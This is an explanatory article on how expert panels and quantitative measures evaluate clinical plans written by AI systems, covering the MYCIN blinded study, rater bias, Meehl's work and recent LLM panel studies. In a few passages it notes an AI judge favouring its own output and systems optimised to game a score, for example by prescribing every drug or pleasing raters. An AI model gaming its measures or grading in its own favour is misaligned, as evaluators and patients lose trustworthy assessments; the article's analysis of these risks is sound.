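# Expert Ratings of AI Clinical Plans: Rubrics, Rater Bias and Quantitative Evaluation

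## Clinical plans and the first blinded expert ratings

A clinical plan proposes which tests to order for a patient, which treatment to give and at what dose, what to monitor, and when to refer and follow up. Doctors write these plans, and now AI systems do too. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and produce text in reply. The usual way to evaluate their plans is to ask clinicians to score them. The survey *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026) describes expert evaluation as the gold standard for medical reasoning systems, but notes that experts are expensive and slow and that they disagree with one another.

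The method is much older than language models. Researchers at Stanford University used it in the 1970s to test MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics. In their 1979 evaluation, outside experts judged plans for written cases without being told which plans were MYCIN's and which were written by people. The evaluation had most of the features of a present-day study and ran into most of the same difficulties.

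### Why a plan is harder to mark than a diagnosis

Medical educators call the thinking behind a clinical plan management reasoning. *Management reasoning scripts*, a study of simulated consultations, defines it as combining medical knowledge with the patient's preferences and situation to make decisions about treatment, further testing, follow-up visits and limited resources. The patient's preferences and situation also make a plan harder to grade than a diagnosis. A diagnosis is roughly a classification, such as whether a patient has tuberculosis, and a laboratory test can often settle it. A plan, however, has to suit a particular person in a particular health system, and Parsons, Kelleher and colleagues (2026) note in *Phenotypes of Management Reasoning Struggle in Postgraduate Medical Education* that there is rarely a single correct one.

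Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, give the example of a two-centimeter nodule found by chance in the upper lobe of a hospital patient's lung. The risk of cancer is high. If the patient is unlikely to come back, an immediate biopsy may be right. If the health system can organize the follow-up, a scheduled outpatient biopsy is acceptable. A patient reluctant to have an invasive procedure might have a PET scan instead, and for someone with a limited life expectancy, a series of scans over time may be enough. A rater who knows only the size and position of the nodule cannot choose among these plans. If the written case omits the patient's circumstances, two raters may make different assumptions about them and give the same plan different marks, even if both are careful.

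Some plans are still unacceptable. Parsons and colleagues interviewed the leaders of US residency programs about trainees who struggled with management. They heard about one who concluded that a patient was short of fluid and then planned to continue the treatment that was removing fluid. It is hard to think of a preference or a local circumstance that would justify that plan. Experts who mark plans therefore have to decide which ones are acceptable, and they can disagree about that even when they share a first choice.

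Patient outcomes cannot replace expert opinion in judging clinical plans, partly for a logical reason. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) treats this as a problem of missing data: nobody can observe what treatment A would have done for a patient who received treatment B. Suppose a patient with pneumonia takes the drug her doctor chose and recovers in nine days, while an AI system had proposed a different drug. On that drug she might have recovered in five days, or died, and nobody can determine which from her actual recovery. A randomized trial, which assigns treatments by lot, lets researchers compare the average results of two groups, but they still see only one of the two outcomes for each patient, and in practice some patients drop out or do not take the assigned treatment. Dominitz and Manski stress that a larger trial of the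 same kind does not remove the problem. When an AI system writes a plan for a paper case, there is no outcome to observe because no patient ever receives the plan.

Even the observed outcome is an unreliable measure of how good the plan was. MYCIN's developers pointed out in *The Problem of Evaluation*, their account of testing the program, that patients may die of an overwhelming infection despite the best available treatment, and that some improve on the wrong antibiotic.

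### How raters score a plan

Most studies have everyone answer the same vignette, a written patient case, so that differences among the plans cannot come from differences among the patients. In infectious disease, MYCIN's field, most tests of language models still use vignettes or questions drawn from guidelines, according to *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing*. Goh and colleagues used five vignettes to compare physicians who could use the language model GPT-4 with physicians who had only their usual reference sources.

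A simulated consultation comes closer to practice. Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, tested AMIE, a Google research system that interviews patients by text chat and then writes a plan. Actors played the patients in 100 cases of three visits each, once with AMIE and once with a primary care physician. Liévin and colleagues concede that they constructed cases with definitive answers and constrained them so that raters could score them reliably. The drawback is that this removes some of the ambiguity that makes plans hard to mark.

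The rater then needs a scale. It may have two options ("free of significant errors": yes or no) or five, as in the AMIE study's question about how appropriate the plan was overall. That question produces a holistic score, a single mark for the whole plan. The score is still holistic if the rater was told to consider several criteria. The alternative is to score each dimension, or aspect of quality, separately. The specialists in the AMIE study did both. After the first visit, they judged 95% of AMIE's plans appropriate overall, against 72% of the physicians'. The gap was wider, 96% to 62%, on whether the treatment recommendations were precise enough. Precision here meant naming the antibiotic, its dose, its route and the length of the course, instead of only advising an antibiotic. On whether the plans selected applicable guidelines, the figures were 91% and 87%, a difference too small to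 distinguish from chance. The overall mark shows that the specialists preferred AMIE's plans, but not that the two sides were about equally good at finding the right guideline.

A rubric, a written list of criteria that may carry different weights, gives raters more guidance on what to reward. For each vignette, Goh and colleagues had a group of five, most of them outside clinicians, agree on a rubric that gave points for every answer the group thought reasonable and deducted none for wrong answers. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that language models tend to write at length and that physicians with GPT-4 may have gained points through verbosity alone. If so, that would be rater bias in the broad sense, a systematic shift in scores caused by something other than the quality of the plan.

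Blinding addresses one source of such bias, the rater's knowledge of who or what wrote the plan. The graders in Goh and colleagues' trial did not know whether an answer came from a physician with GPT-4, a physician without it, or GPT-4 alone. In the AMIE study, everyone communicated by text, partly because it would have been much harder to conceal a computer in voice or video conversations. Blinding does not address bias from a rater's own habits of practice, as the MYCIN ratings showed.

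Reliability is how closely repeated or independent ratings of the same plan agree. In Goh and colleagues' trial, two graders scored each answer, and on 328 of 400 answers their scores fell within the preset margin of a tenth of the final score. Kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.80 overall but 0.58 on the first case. The graders had practiced on two earlier sets of answers and settled their differences in person, so this was agreement between people who had learned to apply one rubric in the same way. Graders who had never worked together and had no rubric would probably agree less.

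Validity is how well a score measures what it is meant to measure, here the quality of care. High reliability does not guarantee validity. For example, graders who all rewarded length would agree closely with one another. Goh and colleagues say that nobody has gathered evidence for the validity of their rubric outside the trial.

One way to check validity is to compare scores with a reference standard that is independent of the rater's opinion. Each AMIE case came with a treatment plan that followed two British collections of guidelines, and researchers now also use measures such as radiation dose, cost and harm. For an infection, an obvious standard is the organism that the laboratory eventually identifies, which the MYCIN study used.

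### MYCIN before blinding

MYCIN was an expert system, a program that chained together several hundred if-then rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. Edward Shortliffe, who built it as his doctoral project, ran the first formal evaluation and reported it in his 1974 dissertation. Five infectious disease faculty members and fellows reviewed the program's advice on 15 patients and approved of just under 75% of it. The reviewers knew that the advice came from a computer, and the developers saw signs that they were applying different, perhaps stricter, criteria than they would have applied to a human consultant. All five also worked at Stanford, where MYCIN was developed, which raised doubts about whether doctors elsewhere, with other prescribing habits, would agree.

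For a second study, the team recruited ten raters, five of them from other centers, paid them a small fee and gave them copies of the patients' charts. Some took more than a year to return their forms. Approval was again about 75%. The raters still knew they were judging a computer, and some of their comments were more about computers than antibiotics. One objected that the program lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is" and that one would have to see the patient to judge. That may well be true, but the same objection would apply to a specialist who had only the chart.

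The 75% discouraged the developers, who had felt that a majority of experts should approve the program's advice in at least 90% of cases before any hospital used it. But no human plan had gone through the same process, so they did not know what score a good specialist would have earned. They later said the second study was hard to interpret because raters who knew the source of the advice may have been biased, and because the specialists disagreed about the best treatment for each patient. Hiding the authorship would deal with the bias. The specialists would still disagree, but if the same raters also judged human experts' plans, the team could see how high a score was achievable.

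### The blinded study

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, did both. They moved from blood infections to meningitis, and to choosing treatment before the laboratory has identified the cause. The book chapter version of the study, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, describes the design in detail. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. These had to include one to three viral cases, at least one tuberculous and one fungal case, and bacterial cases with and without visible organisms in the spinal fluid. MYCIN and eight people received a written summary of each case up to the point of treatment. The eight were five Stanford specialists, a senior fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student, and they could consult any book and take as long as they liked. The treatment actually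 given by the county hospital's doctors was also included, for a total of ten prescribers.

The raters were eight specialists from outside Stanford who had published on the management of meningitis. They saw the ten plans for each case in random order and in a uniform format, and did not know that a computer had written one of them. They were told to write down their own recommendation first and then give each plan a single holistic rating: equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The eight raters each assessed ten plans for each of ten cases, giving 800 assessments. In the results below, "acceptable" combines the first two categories.

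| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases in which most raters accepted the plan (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable pathogen (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty-1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty-2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty-3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
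| Faculty-4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty-5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The raters accepted 65% of MYCIN's plans, against a mean of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists. Taken together, the differences among the ten prescribers were larger than chance would readily produce, and the student came last, which is some evidence that the ratings tracked competence. But the top scores were close, with MYCIN only two ratings out of 80 ahead of Faculty-1. The data are much stronger evidence that MYCIN's drug choices were about as acceptable as these specialists' than that they were better.

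The blinded ratings also made the earlier 75%, which had disappointed MYCIN's developers, look better. Most raters accepted MYCIN's plan in seven of the ten cases, a similar share, but accepted each of the five faculty members' plans in no more than five. The specialists also fell short of the 90% target. The studies cannot establish how much bias the blinding removed, because both the infections and the raters changed between the second study and the third.

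### Two yardsticks, two rankings

The last column of the table gives the reference standard, which is whether the prescribed drugs would have worked against the organism eventually identified. MYCIN had the highest expert rating and tied for first on this measure. The two measures ranked the human prescribers differently. Faculty-1 had the highest rating among them, followed by Faculty-2 and the fellow, but each of the three left one treatable infection uncovered. Faculty-5, whom the raters placed below the resident, covered every treatable infection.

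This is too little evidence to conclude that the raters judged badly. One miss in ten cases is not enough to rank anyone on, and five of the study's seven misses came from a single case of tuberculous meningitis. Coverage is also a flawed measure, because a doctor can score perfectly by prescribing everything. The county hospital's doctors never missed a pathogen, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight one drug or none would have sufficed. Extra drugs can cause toxic effects and further infections, which a count of missed pathogens leaves out. Coverage also depends partly on luck. MYCIN's developers argued that a plan covering the four most likely bacteria should not be called wrong just because a fifth, which no expert expected, turns out to be the cause. They preferred to call the program correct when it agreed with the experts, even if the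 program and the experts all later proved mistaken.

That preference depends heavily on what the experts' agreement consists of, and one of the ten cases shows how agreement could arise. The patient had meningococcal meningitis, and MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as had four of the eight raters. The other four had added a second antibiotic, chloramphenicol, until the laboratory identified the organism, and they rated MYCIN's plan as not acceptable. The panel therefore split four to four according to what each rater had prescribed. Penicillin alone covered the organism, but the objection was reasonable because nobody knew what the organism was at the time of the decision, and a second drug guards against the alternatives. Still, the four ratings showed little about MYCIN beyond the fact that its plan differed from the raters' own. The "acceptable alternative" category was meant to let raters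 approve such a plan, but none of the four used it.

MYCIN failed to get majority approval in two other cases for a similar reason. It prescribed penicillin alone for a streptococcal infection and for listeria, where most of the raters had chosen two drugs. This kind of rating partly measures how closely a plan resembles the rater's own, so a prescriber who consistently prescribes fewer drugs will lose marks from every rater who prefers more.

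Resemblance to a rater's own plan does not fully explain the ratings. In 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the MYCIN group, reanalyzed the 800 assessments, and *The Problem of Evaluation* includes his results. On average, two raters agreed on whether a plan was acceptable 59% of the time. The panel as a whole accepted 53.5% of the plans, and two people accepting plans at random at that rate would agree about half the time, so the experts agreed not much more often than chance. On 53 of the 100 plans there was no two-thirds majority either way. Letsinger found no simple explanation. Differences between lenient and strict raters did not predict who disagreed with whom, there was only weak evidence of rival schools of thought, and the disagreement was spread fairly evenly over cases and prescribers. Much of it concerned treatments that none of the raters had recommended, which resemblance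 to a rater's own plan cannot explain as simply.

The raters were not always consistent with themselves either. In 15 instances, a rater rejected a plan identical to his own recommendation. In 22 instances, a rater gave different marks to identical treatments for the same patient, a large number compared with MYCIN's lead of two ratings over Faculty-1. Part of the reason may be that the forms also showed doses. Raters were told to ignore these when judging the choice of drug, but apparently they sometimes did not.

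The raters may not have formed their own plans independently. They were asked to write them on the first page of the form, but the ten prescribers' plans were on the next page, and a rater could read those first. Letsinger had the raters' own plans judged by their fellow raters, wherever these matched a plan already in the study. They averaged 70%, and half of the raters scored above MYCIN. The developers suspected that some raters had used the list to refresh their memories. If so, the plans under review had helped shape the opinions used as the standard for judging them.

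Agreement with specialists is still a common test in MYCIN's field. The review *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* covers twelve studies of the models' advice on antibiotics and puts their average agreement with infectious disease specialists at about 50%. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two specialists would have agreed with each other on the same patients. In the MYCIN study, ten prescribers working from identical summaries produced between them an average of 4.2 different treatments per case.

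## Rater error and the argument for quantitative evaluation

The MYCIN raters disagreed with one another, and in some cases most of them shared a preference for more drugs. A larger panel would have reduced the effect of the disagreement, because strict and lenient raters partly cancel out, but it would not have reduced the effect of the shared preference if the new members had it too. Whether evaluators should recruit more experts or look for something other than expert opinion depends largely on which problem is bigger.

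### A model of a rating

Suppose raters mark clinical plans on a ten-point scale. A simple model treats each mark as a sum of five parts:

score = average + plan quality + rater's severity + shared shift + noise

The average is the mean mark over all plans and raters, and plan quality is how far this plan truly lies above or below it. Severity is a rater's tendency to mark low or high. The shared shift is the amount that all raters add or subtract because an AI system wrote the plan or because the plan has features typical of AI writing, regardless of its quality. It is zero for plans written by people. Noise is the remaining variation between marks, from causes such as tiredness or a misread dose.

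If k raters mark the same plan independently and the evaluator averages their marks, severity and noise tend to cancel, and their combined variance falls to 1/k of its value for one rater. Averaging does not reduce the shared shift, because it is the same in every mark. If σ is the standard deviation of severity and noise together and b is the shared shift, the expected squared error of the average is σ²/k + b².

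As an illustration, take a standard deviation of 1.7 points and a shared shift of −0.5:

| Raters | Error variance | Squared bias | Total squared error | Share due to the shared shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.89 | 0.25 | 3.14 | 8% |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 1.21 | 21% |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 46% |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 72% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 90% |

The shared shift hardly matters for a single rater, but with twelve or more raters it contributes more error to the average than the differences between raters do. A large panel can also make the average look more accurate than it is. With 100 raters, the average would be half a point too low, but the usual 95% confidence interval would extend only a third of a point either side of it, so the interval would usually miss the plan's true quality.

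Most studies compare AI plans with human ones. If the same raters mark both, severity cancels out, because a strict rater is strict with both. The shared shift remains, because it affects only one side. In the evaluation in *An Agentic Generative Large Language Model for Treatment Planning of Colorectal Cancer* (2026), for example, five oncologists marked 237 plans for 79 cases without knowing the source of each plan. Oncologists had written a third of the plans, and two language models had written the rest. The statistical analysis adjusts for strict raters and for cases that attract low marks. The effect it attributes to the plan's source still combines the difference in quality with any shared shift, and no analysis of the marks alone can separate the two.

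Blinding does not remove a shift in ratings caused by the text, such as one from raters' shared preference for long plans. Researchers can measure the effect of the author's identity by naming different authors on the same plan. To measure the effect of the text, they have to vary the style while keeping the content fixed, or find independent evidence of the plan's quality.

The model does not account for raters' shared training. Specialists who trained at the same hospital probably share some errors, which behave like the shared shift, so ten of them provide less information than ten independent raters. The model also gives each rater a single level of severity, although a doctor may be strict about safety and lenient about cost.

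### From rater error to measurement

The case for quantitative evaluation starts from these errors:

1. The score that a plan receives depends on who rates it.
2. Part of that dependence has nothing to do with the plan's quality.
3. Rubrics reduce that part but do not eliminate it.
4. Some quantities that anyone can compute from a plan track benefit to patients.
5. Evaluation should therefore rest more on those quantities and less on ratings.

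The first four statements are empirical, but some are harder to check than others. Premise 1 is easy to test by giving the same plan to two raters, and the MYCIN ratings support it. Premise 2 is harder to test because researchers need some idea of what quality is. The clearest evidence would be a mark that changes when the quality cannot have changed. The MYCIN raters' inconsistent marks for identical treatments come close, although the doses may have differed. To test premise 3, researchers can compare marks with and without a rubric, or see how much disagreement remains when trained graders use one. Some disagreement remained in Goh and colleagues' trial, especially on the first case.

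The argument depends most on Premise 4, which needs evidence about patients, and that is much more expensive to collect. A plausible indicator of good care does not always improve when outcomes do, or the reverse. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput et al., 2026) cites a randomized trial in primary care in which an AI system improved the quality of treatment plans without a statistically significant fall in treatment failure over 14 days. The trial may have been too small or too short to detect a benefit, but anyone who looked only at plan quality would have assumed there was one. Premise 4 may also hold for some parts of a plan and not others. For example, the total radiation dose from a series of scans is easy to calculate, but it does not predict whether the patient will come back for them.

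The recommendation also assumes that the computed quantity has a smaller error than the panel it would replace. Two people who apply the same formula to the same plan get the same number, so rater severity and noise disappear. The remaining error is the gap between the quantity and the benefit to the patient. In the example above, ten raters have a total squared error of 0.54. A noiseless quantity on the same scale would do better only if its typical gap were below about 0.73 points, the square root of 0.54. The case for measurement is therefore stronger against a panel of two or three than against a large one, and stronger when there is reason to suspect a large shift shared by all the raters.

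### What counts as quantitative

People use "quantitative evaluation" for three different practices, and premise 4 supports only one of them.

One kind of quantitative evaluation attaches numbers to opinions. The oncologists in the colorectal cancer study gave marks from 1 to 5 for correctness, currency, safety, readability and completeness. Researchers can average these marks and calculate how closely the raters agree, but each mark is still a rater's opinion, with all the errors that the rater model describes.

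Another approach is to automate the application of expert criteria. *TheraAgent* (2026), a system that writes treatment plans, uses a language model as a judge to score plans from 0 to 100 on seven dimensions, such as completeness, potential for harm and agreement with scientific consensus. The judge's prompt can include guidelines and examples of scored plans. An AI judge is still a rater, although the hundred-point scale may suggest precision. Using one judge for every plan eliminates differences between raters, but any preference it has for a certain style will consistently shift the scores. A judge can also favor its own work, as *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) reports for GPT-5.5. Averaging scores over repeated runs would reduce random error but would not remove these biases.

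Automated scoring also depends on experts to validate it. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework, developed mostly at Google, that combines multiple-choice tests, AI judges and expert review, with human judgment as the ground truth for all three. In this approach, AI judges can apply expert opinion to far more plans than experts could read, but if the experts share a bias, an AI judge that matches them well will reproduce it.

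Premise 4 supports measurement against a reference standard, such as the organism that caused the infection in each MYCIN case, the cost of a plan's tests or the radiation dose from its scans.

Real evaluations often mix these practices. Bergamaschi and colleagues used software to turn 436 articles from *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians, into 3,200 patient scenarios with criteria for a good answer. An AI judge then grades each plan against the criteria on a four-point scale from "major deviation" to "adherent". The criteria come from a source published before any of the plans were written, so this is closer to measurement than a panel's ratings are. But it still relies on expert judgment, because *BMJ Best Practice* gives expert opinion where evidence is scarce, and Bergamaschi and colleagues calibrated the judge against physicians' ratings of AI plans for 200 scenarios.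 The resulting percentage measures adherence to a respected reference work, as a language model interprets it, and how that adherence relates to patient benefit is a separate question.

### Meehl and the formula

Psychologists had a similar dispute decades earlier. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl asked whether clinicians or formulas predict more accurately when both have the same information. He considered predictions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole or a depressed patient would attempt suicide outside the hospital.

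Some of the formulas were very crude. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted how prisoners would do on parole by counting how many of 21 favorable factors each man had. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 of these factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

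*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) summarizes 136 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with a formula's. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the two were about equal in another 64, and the clinicians were clearly more accurate in eight. A clear difference was one about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. In most of the studies, the clinicians had more information than the formula. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full account of this meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, reports an average advantage of about 10% for formulas. Recht also summarizes a 2006 meta-analysis of 48 comparisons, in which 52% favored statistical methods and 10% favored clinicians.

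Reviews confined to medicine are less favorable to formulas. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, found 46 comparisons between diagnostic rules and doctors' judgment, for conditions such as blood clots, fractures and appendicitis. The rules missed a similar share of cases in 36 comparisons, a larger share in eight and a smaller share in two, where they also raised more false alarms. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, reviewed 41 studies that predicted how patients would fare. They compared how often models and clinicians gave a higher risk to a patient who went on to have the outcome than to one who did not. The median was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the clinicians, where a coin toss would score 0.5. The models' probabilities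 were closer to the actual frequencies in the four studies that compared this. However, 39 of the 41 studies had a high risk of bias, so a small difference in either direction is weak evidence.

Meehl's work is relevant to rating plans partly because he separated the kind of data from the way of combining them. A formula can use opinions as inputs. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, Wittman predicted the results from 30 variables, some of them highly interpretive, such as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Wittman combined them into a score using simple weights assigned by judgment. The score correctly predicted 90% of the remissions, while the psychiatric staff predicted 52%. The lesson for clinical plans may be that experts can go on judging safety, feasibility and so on, while a fixed formula combines their marks into a total. The total would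 still be based on opinions, but the raters would no longer decide case by case how much each aspect counts.

Recht argues that formulas win partly because of how researchers score forecasts. Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 30 of them relapse. A forecaster states a probability of relapse for each patient, and the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 for a relapse and 0 otherwise. If patients with the same record must all get the same forecast, forecasting the group's relapse rate of 0.30 for everyone gives the lowest possible average penalty, 0.21. A doctor who is confident that nobody will relapse, and so forecasts 0 for everyone, has an average penalty of 0.30. Judging forecasts by their average score therefore makes a statistical forecast the best one almost by definition, which Recht calls metrical determinism.

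A clinician can do better by knowing something missing from the record. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Meehl accepted that clinicians notice such things, but he argued that researchers should count how often clinicians are right when they make an exception.

The same reasoning applies to scores for clinical plans. If plans are scored on adherence to a guideline, a system that always follows the guideline gets a perfect score, and a doctor who departs from it for a good reason loses marks. A high score shows that the system does well on what the evaluators chose to measure, so it is informative only to the extent that they chose the right measure.

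Meehl's evidence also applies only partly to clinical plans. His questions had a short list of possible answers, and the correct one could eventually be known. Recht notes that Meehl considered clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions, and writing a plan is an open-ended task. Some clinicians objected that their job was to change outcomes, not to predict them. Grove and Meehl replied that choosing an intervention already implies a prediction that it will make a good outcome more likely. That seems right, but the prediction is about the difference between two courses of action, and the patient can follow only one of them. A plan also combines many such predictions with a decision about how much each outcome matters.

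Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic review of the effects of care*, found 27 randomized trials that compared care with and without a diagnostic rule. In most of them, the main outcome was a management decision rather than a patient outcome. The evidence for formulas is therefore strongest for the parts of a plan that depend on a checkable forecast, such as the risk of a blood clot.

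### Objections to measurement

Critics can point out that experts choose what to measure, so measurement only moves their opinions to an earlier stage. This is largely true. Experts write the guidelines, decide which harms to count, and sometimes supply the outcome data. In Wittman's study, the therapy staff met to judge how well each patient had done, and Grove and Meehl suspected that this had inflated the staff's own hit rate.

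But the earlier stage has some advantages. The experts make the choice once, before they see the plans, and they can publish it for others to criticize. They cannot mark down a particular plan because they suspect a computer wrote it. However, any mistake in the standard affects the result for every plan it applies to. Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge that doctors often have sound reasons to depart from guidelines, including a patient's other illnesses, the patient's preferences and local constraints. Guidelines also differ from place to place. Bergamaschi and colleagues built 731 scenarios around differences between the American and international editions of *BMJ Best Practice*, so whether a plan passes can depend on which edition the evaluators chose.

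Goodhart's law is a more serious objection, because it applies even to a well-chosen measure. In Strathern's popular 1997 wording, the law is that a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts that central banks had adopted certain monetary measures as targets, and that in most cases the measures' relationship with inflation then broke down. In AI research this can happen without anyone cheating. A score may track quality well among today's systems but may stop doing so once developers build new systems to raise it. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes this as validity wearing off.

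How much damage this does depends on how the measure goes wrong. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the measure as the true goal plus a gap. If the gap follows a normal distribution, extreme gaps are rare and the law is weak. For example, if the goal and the gap are independent, normal and equally variable, a plan that scores four points above average is on average two points better on the true goal. If very large gaps are much more common than very large values of the goal, a higher score can go with a worse result among the top-scoring plans. This could happen with the count of missed pathogens in the MYCIN study, because a system trained only to minimize that count could learn to prescribe everything.

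One response is to use several measures. Counting unnecessary drugs as well as missed pathogens, for example, would penalize such a system. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) suggests that combining measures may make them more robust, but leaves how best to combine them to future work. Evaluators can also withhold some measures from developers and periodically check whether the scores still track outcomes. Expert ratings need the same precautions. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists tuning toward raters' preferences among the ways a benchmark loses validity, and a developer who trains a system to please a panel may end up with plans whose main merit is that the panel likes them. Goodhart's law is therefore a reason to be careful with any score, and does not by itself favor experts over measurement.

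Another objection is that premise 2 goes too far in treating disagreement between raters as error, because some of it is about values. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists mark 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health problems. The replies were not full clinical plans, but the psychiatrists disagreed in a relevant way about one criterion, how clearly a reply set out the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the replies 2 out of 5 because they did not explicitly remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if a reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that the second marked 4, even though they had a detailed rubric and had practiced together for 90 minutes.

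In the model, a difference in standards between raters would look like a difference in severity, and averaging would appear to correct it. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies, was 0.27 for a single psychiatrist over all criteria and 0.53 for the average of the three. By the standard formula, the average of ten similar raters would reach about 0.79, which most researchers would consider excellent. But on the question of limits, the average would be a compromise between two standards, and Jafari and colleagues point out that such averages may not reflect any psychiatrist's actual view.

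Measurement does not settle a dispute like this either, but it can separate the factual question from the question of how much the fact matters. Software could easily check whether a reply contains the reminder, and the psychiatrists would probably accept the result but still disagree about whether a reply without it is worse. Sanders and colleagues reached a similar point about diagnostic rules. Most of the disagreement between rules and doctors probably came from differences in the threshold for suspecting disease, and the right threshold depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. A panel can leave that trade-off unstated, but evaluators who score plans by a formula have to state it as a number, which others can then dispute.

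A published number is easier to criticize than an unstated preference, but it may be wrong for a particular patient. A patient with a lung nodule who dreads invasive procedures has a reason to accept a higher risk of a missed cancer than another patient would. Raters can allow for this if the vignette mentions it, but a formula that uses the same weights for every patient does not account for it unless the evaluators include the patient's preferences as an input.

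## Expert panels: what they find and how far they agree

Most evaluations of AI clinical plans still use an expert panel, a group of clinicians who score the same plans. The procedure resembles the one the MYCIN team used in 1979, except that panelists now usually score several dimensions on a five-point scale instead of giving one verdict. Their scores are more useful if the panelists agree, but some of the ways researchers report agreement make a panel look more consistent than its members are.

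### How a panel study works

In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) chose 60 cases from 349 outpatient records from 62 hospitals to cover a range of conditions. Real records are closer to practice than invented vignettes, though they contain only what the original doctor asked about and wrote down.

Each of sixteen language models then wrote a report on every case. Sixty doctors took six cases each, so every case also had reports from six doctors. All the reports used the same template, which makes it harder to recognize an author from the layout. The template had fields for the diagnosis, the principle of treatment, the herbs and their doses, instructions for use, and general medical advice.

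Xie and colleagues then removed the names, pooled the reports on each case and shuffled them. Random order matters because a mediocre plan may look better straight after a bad one. Five senior specialists, who had written none of the reports, used a rubric to score each report from 1 to 5 on nine dimensions. A high score meant the report came close to expert expectations and to real practice. The models and doctors produced 1,320 reports in total, so each specialist had to give nearly 12,000 scores.

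Some researchers divide the rating among panel members. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), a study of diabetes counseling, six clinicians divided 288 responses so that three of them rated each one. This halves the number of ratings, but a response can score lower just because it was assigned to three strict raters.

Finally, the researchers average the scores for each plan, compare the AI systems with the doctors, and calculate how far the raters agreed.

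### What recent panels found

In the Chinese medicine study, the best of the models available in September 2025 scored higher than the doctors. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, averaging 0.67 points above the doctors and beating their average score in 58 of the 60 cases. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 scored nearly as high. Three of the four models built for Chinese medicine did much worse than the doctors, and one of them, BianCang, gave 42 of the 60 patients the same diagnosis.

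However, the doctors may have been a weak comparison group. Eleven of the 60 were pediatricians, and although doctors could ask for cases close to their own specialty, the youngest patient was 26. Ten practiced Tuina massage and eight practiced acupuncture, but much of the task was to prescribe herbs.

The quality of the models' prescriptions is also unclear. Most of the leading general-purpose models prescribed more herbs and a higher total dose than the doctors, and some prescriptions included expensive ingredients or substances from protected animals, such as pangolin scales. The specialists still scored the leading models' prescriptions about as high as the doctors', or higher. Xie and colleagues conclude that a high score from blinded experts does not necessarily mean a plan matches clinical practice.

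Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CDTD-Agent*, used many more raters and far fewer plans. Thirty senior clinicians scored six plans for a single patient with complicated type 2 diabetes. Two doctors wrote one plan each, three plans came from general-purpose language models, and one came from CDTD-Agent, a system that looks up textbooks, guidelines and past cases before it writes. For Western medical treatment, the clinicians gave CDTD-Agent's plan an average of 4.07 out of 5, the doctors' plans 4.03 and 3.93, and the general-purpose models' plans only 1.37 to 1.60. Diagnosis scores were much closer together, from 3.70 to 4.33.

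Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a panel of thirty raters cannot replace testing more cases. The panel could measure expert opinion of these six texts fairly precisely, but the ranking might have been different with another patient or a second plan from the same model.

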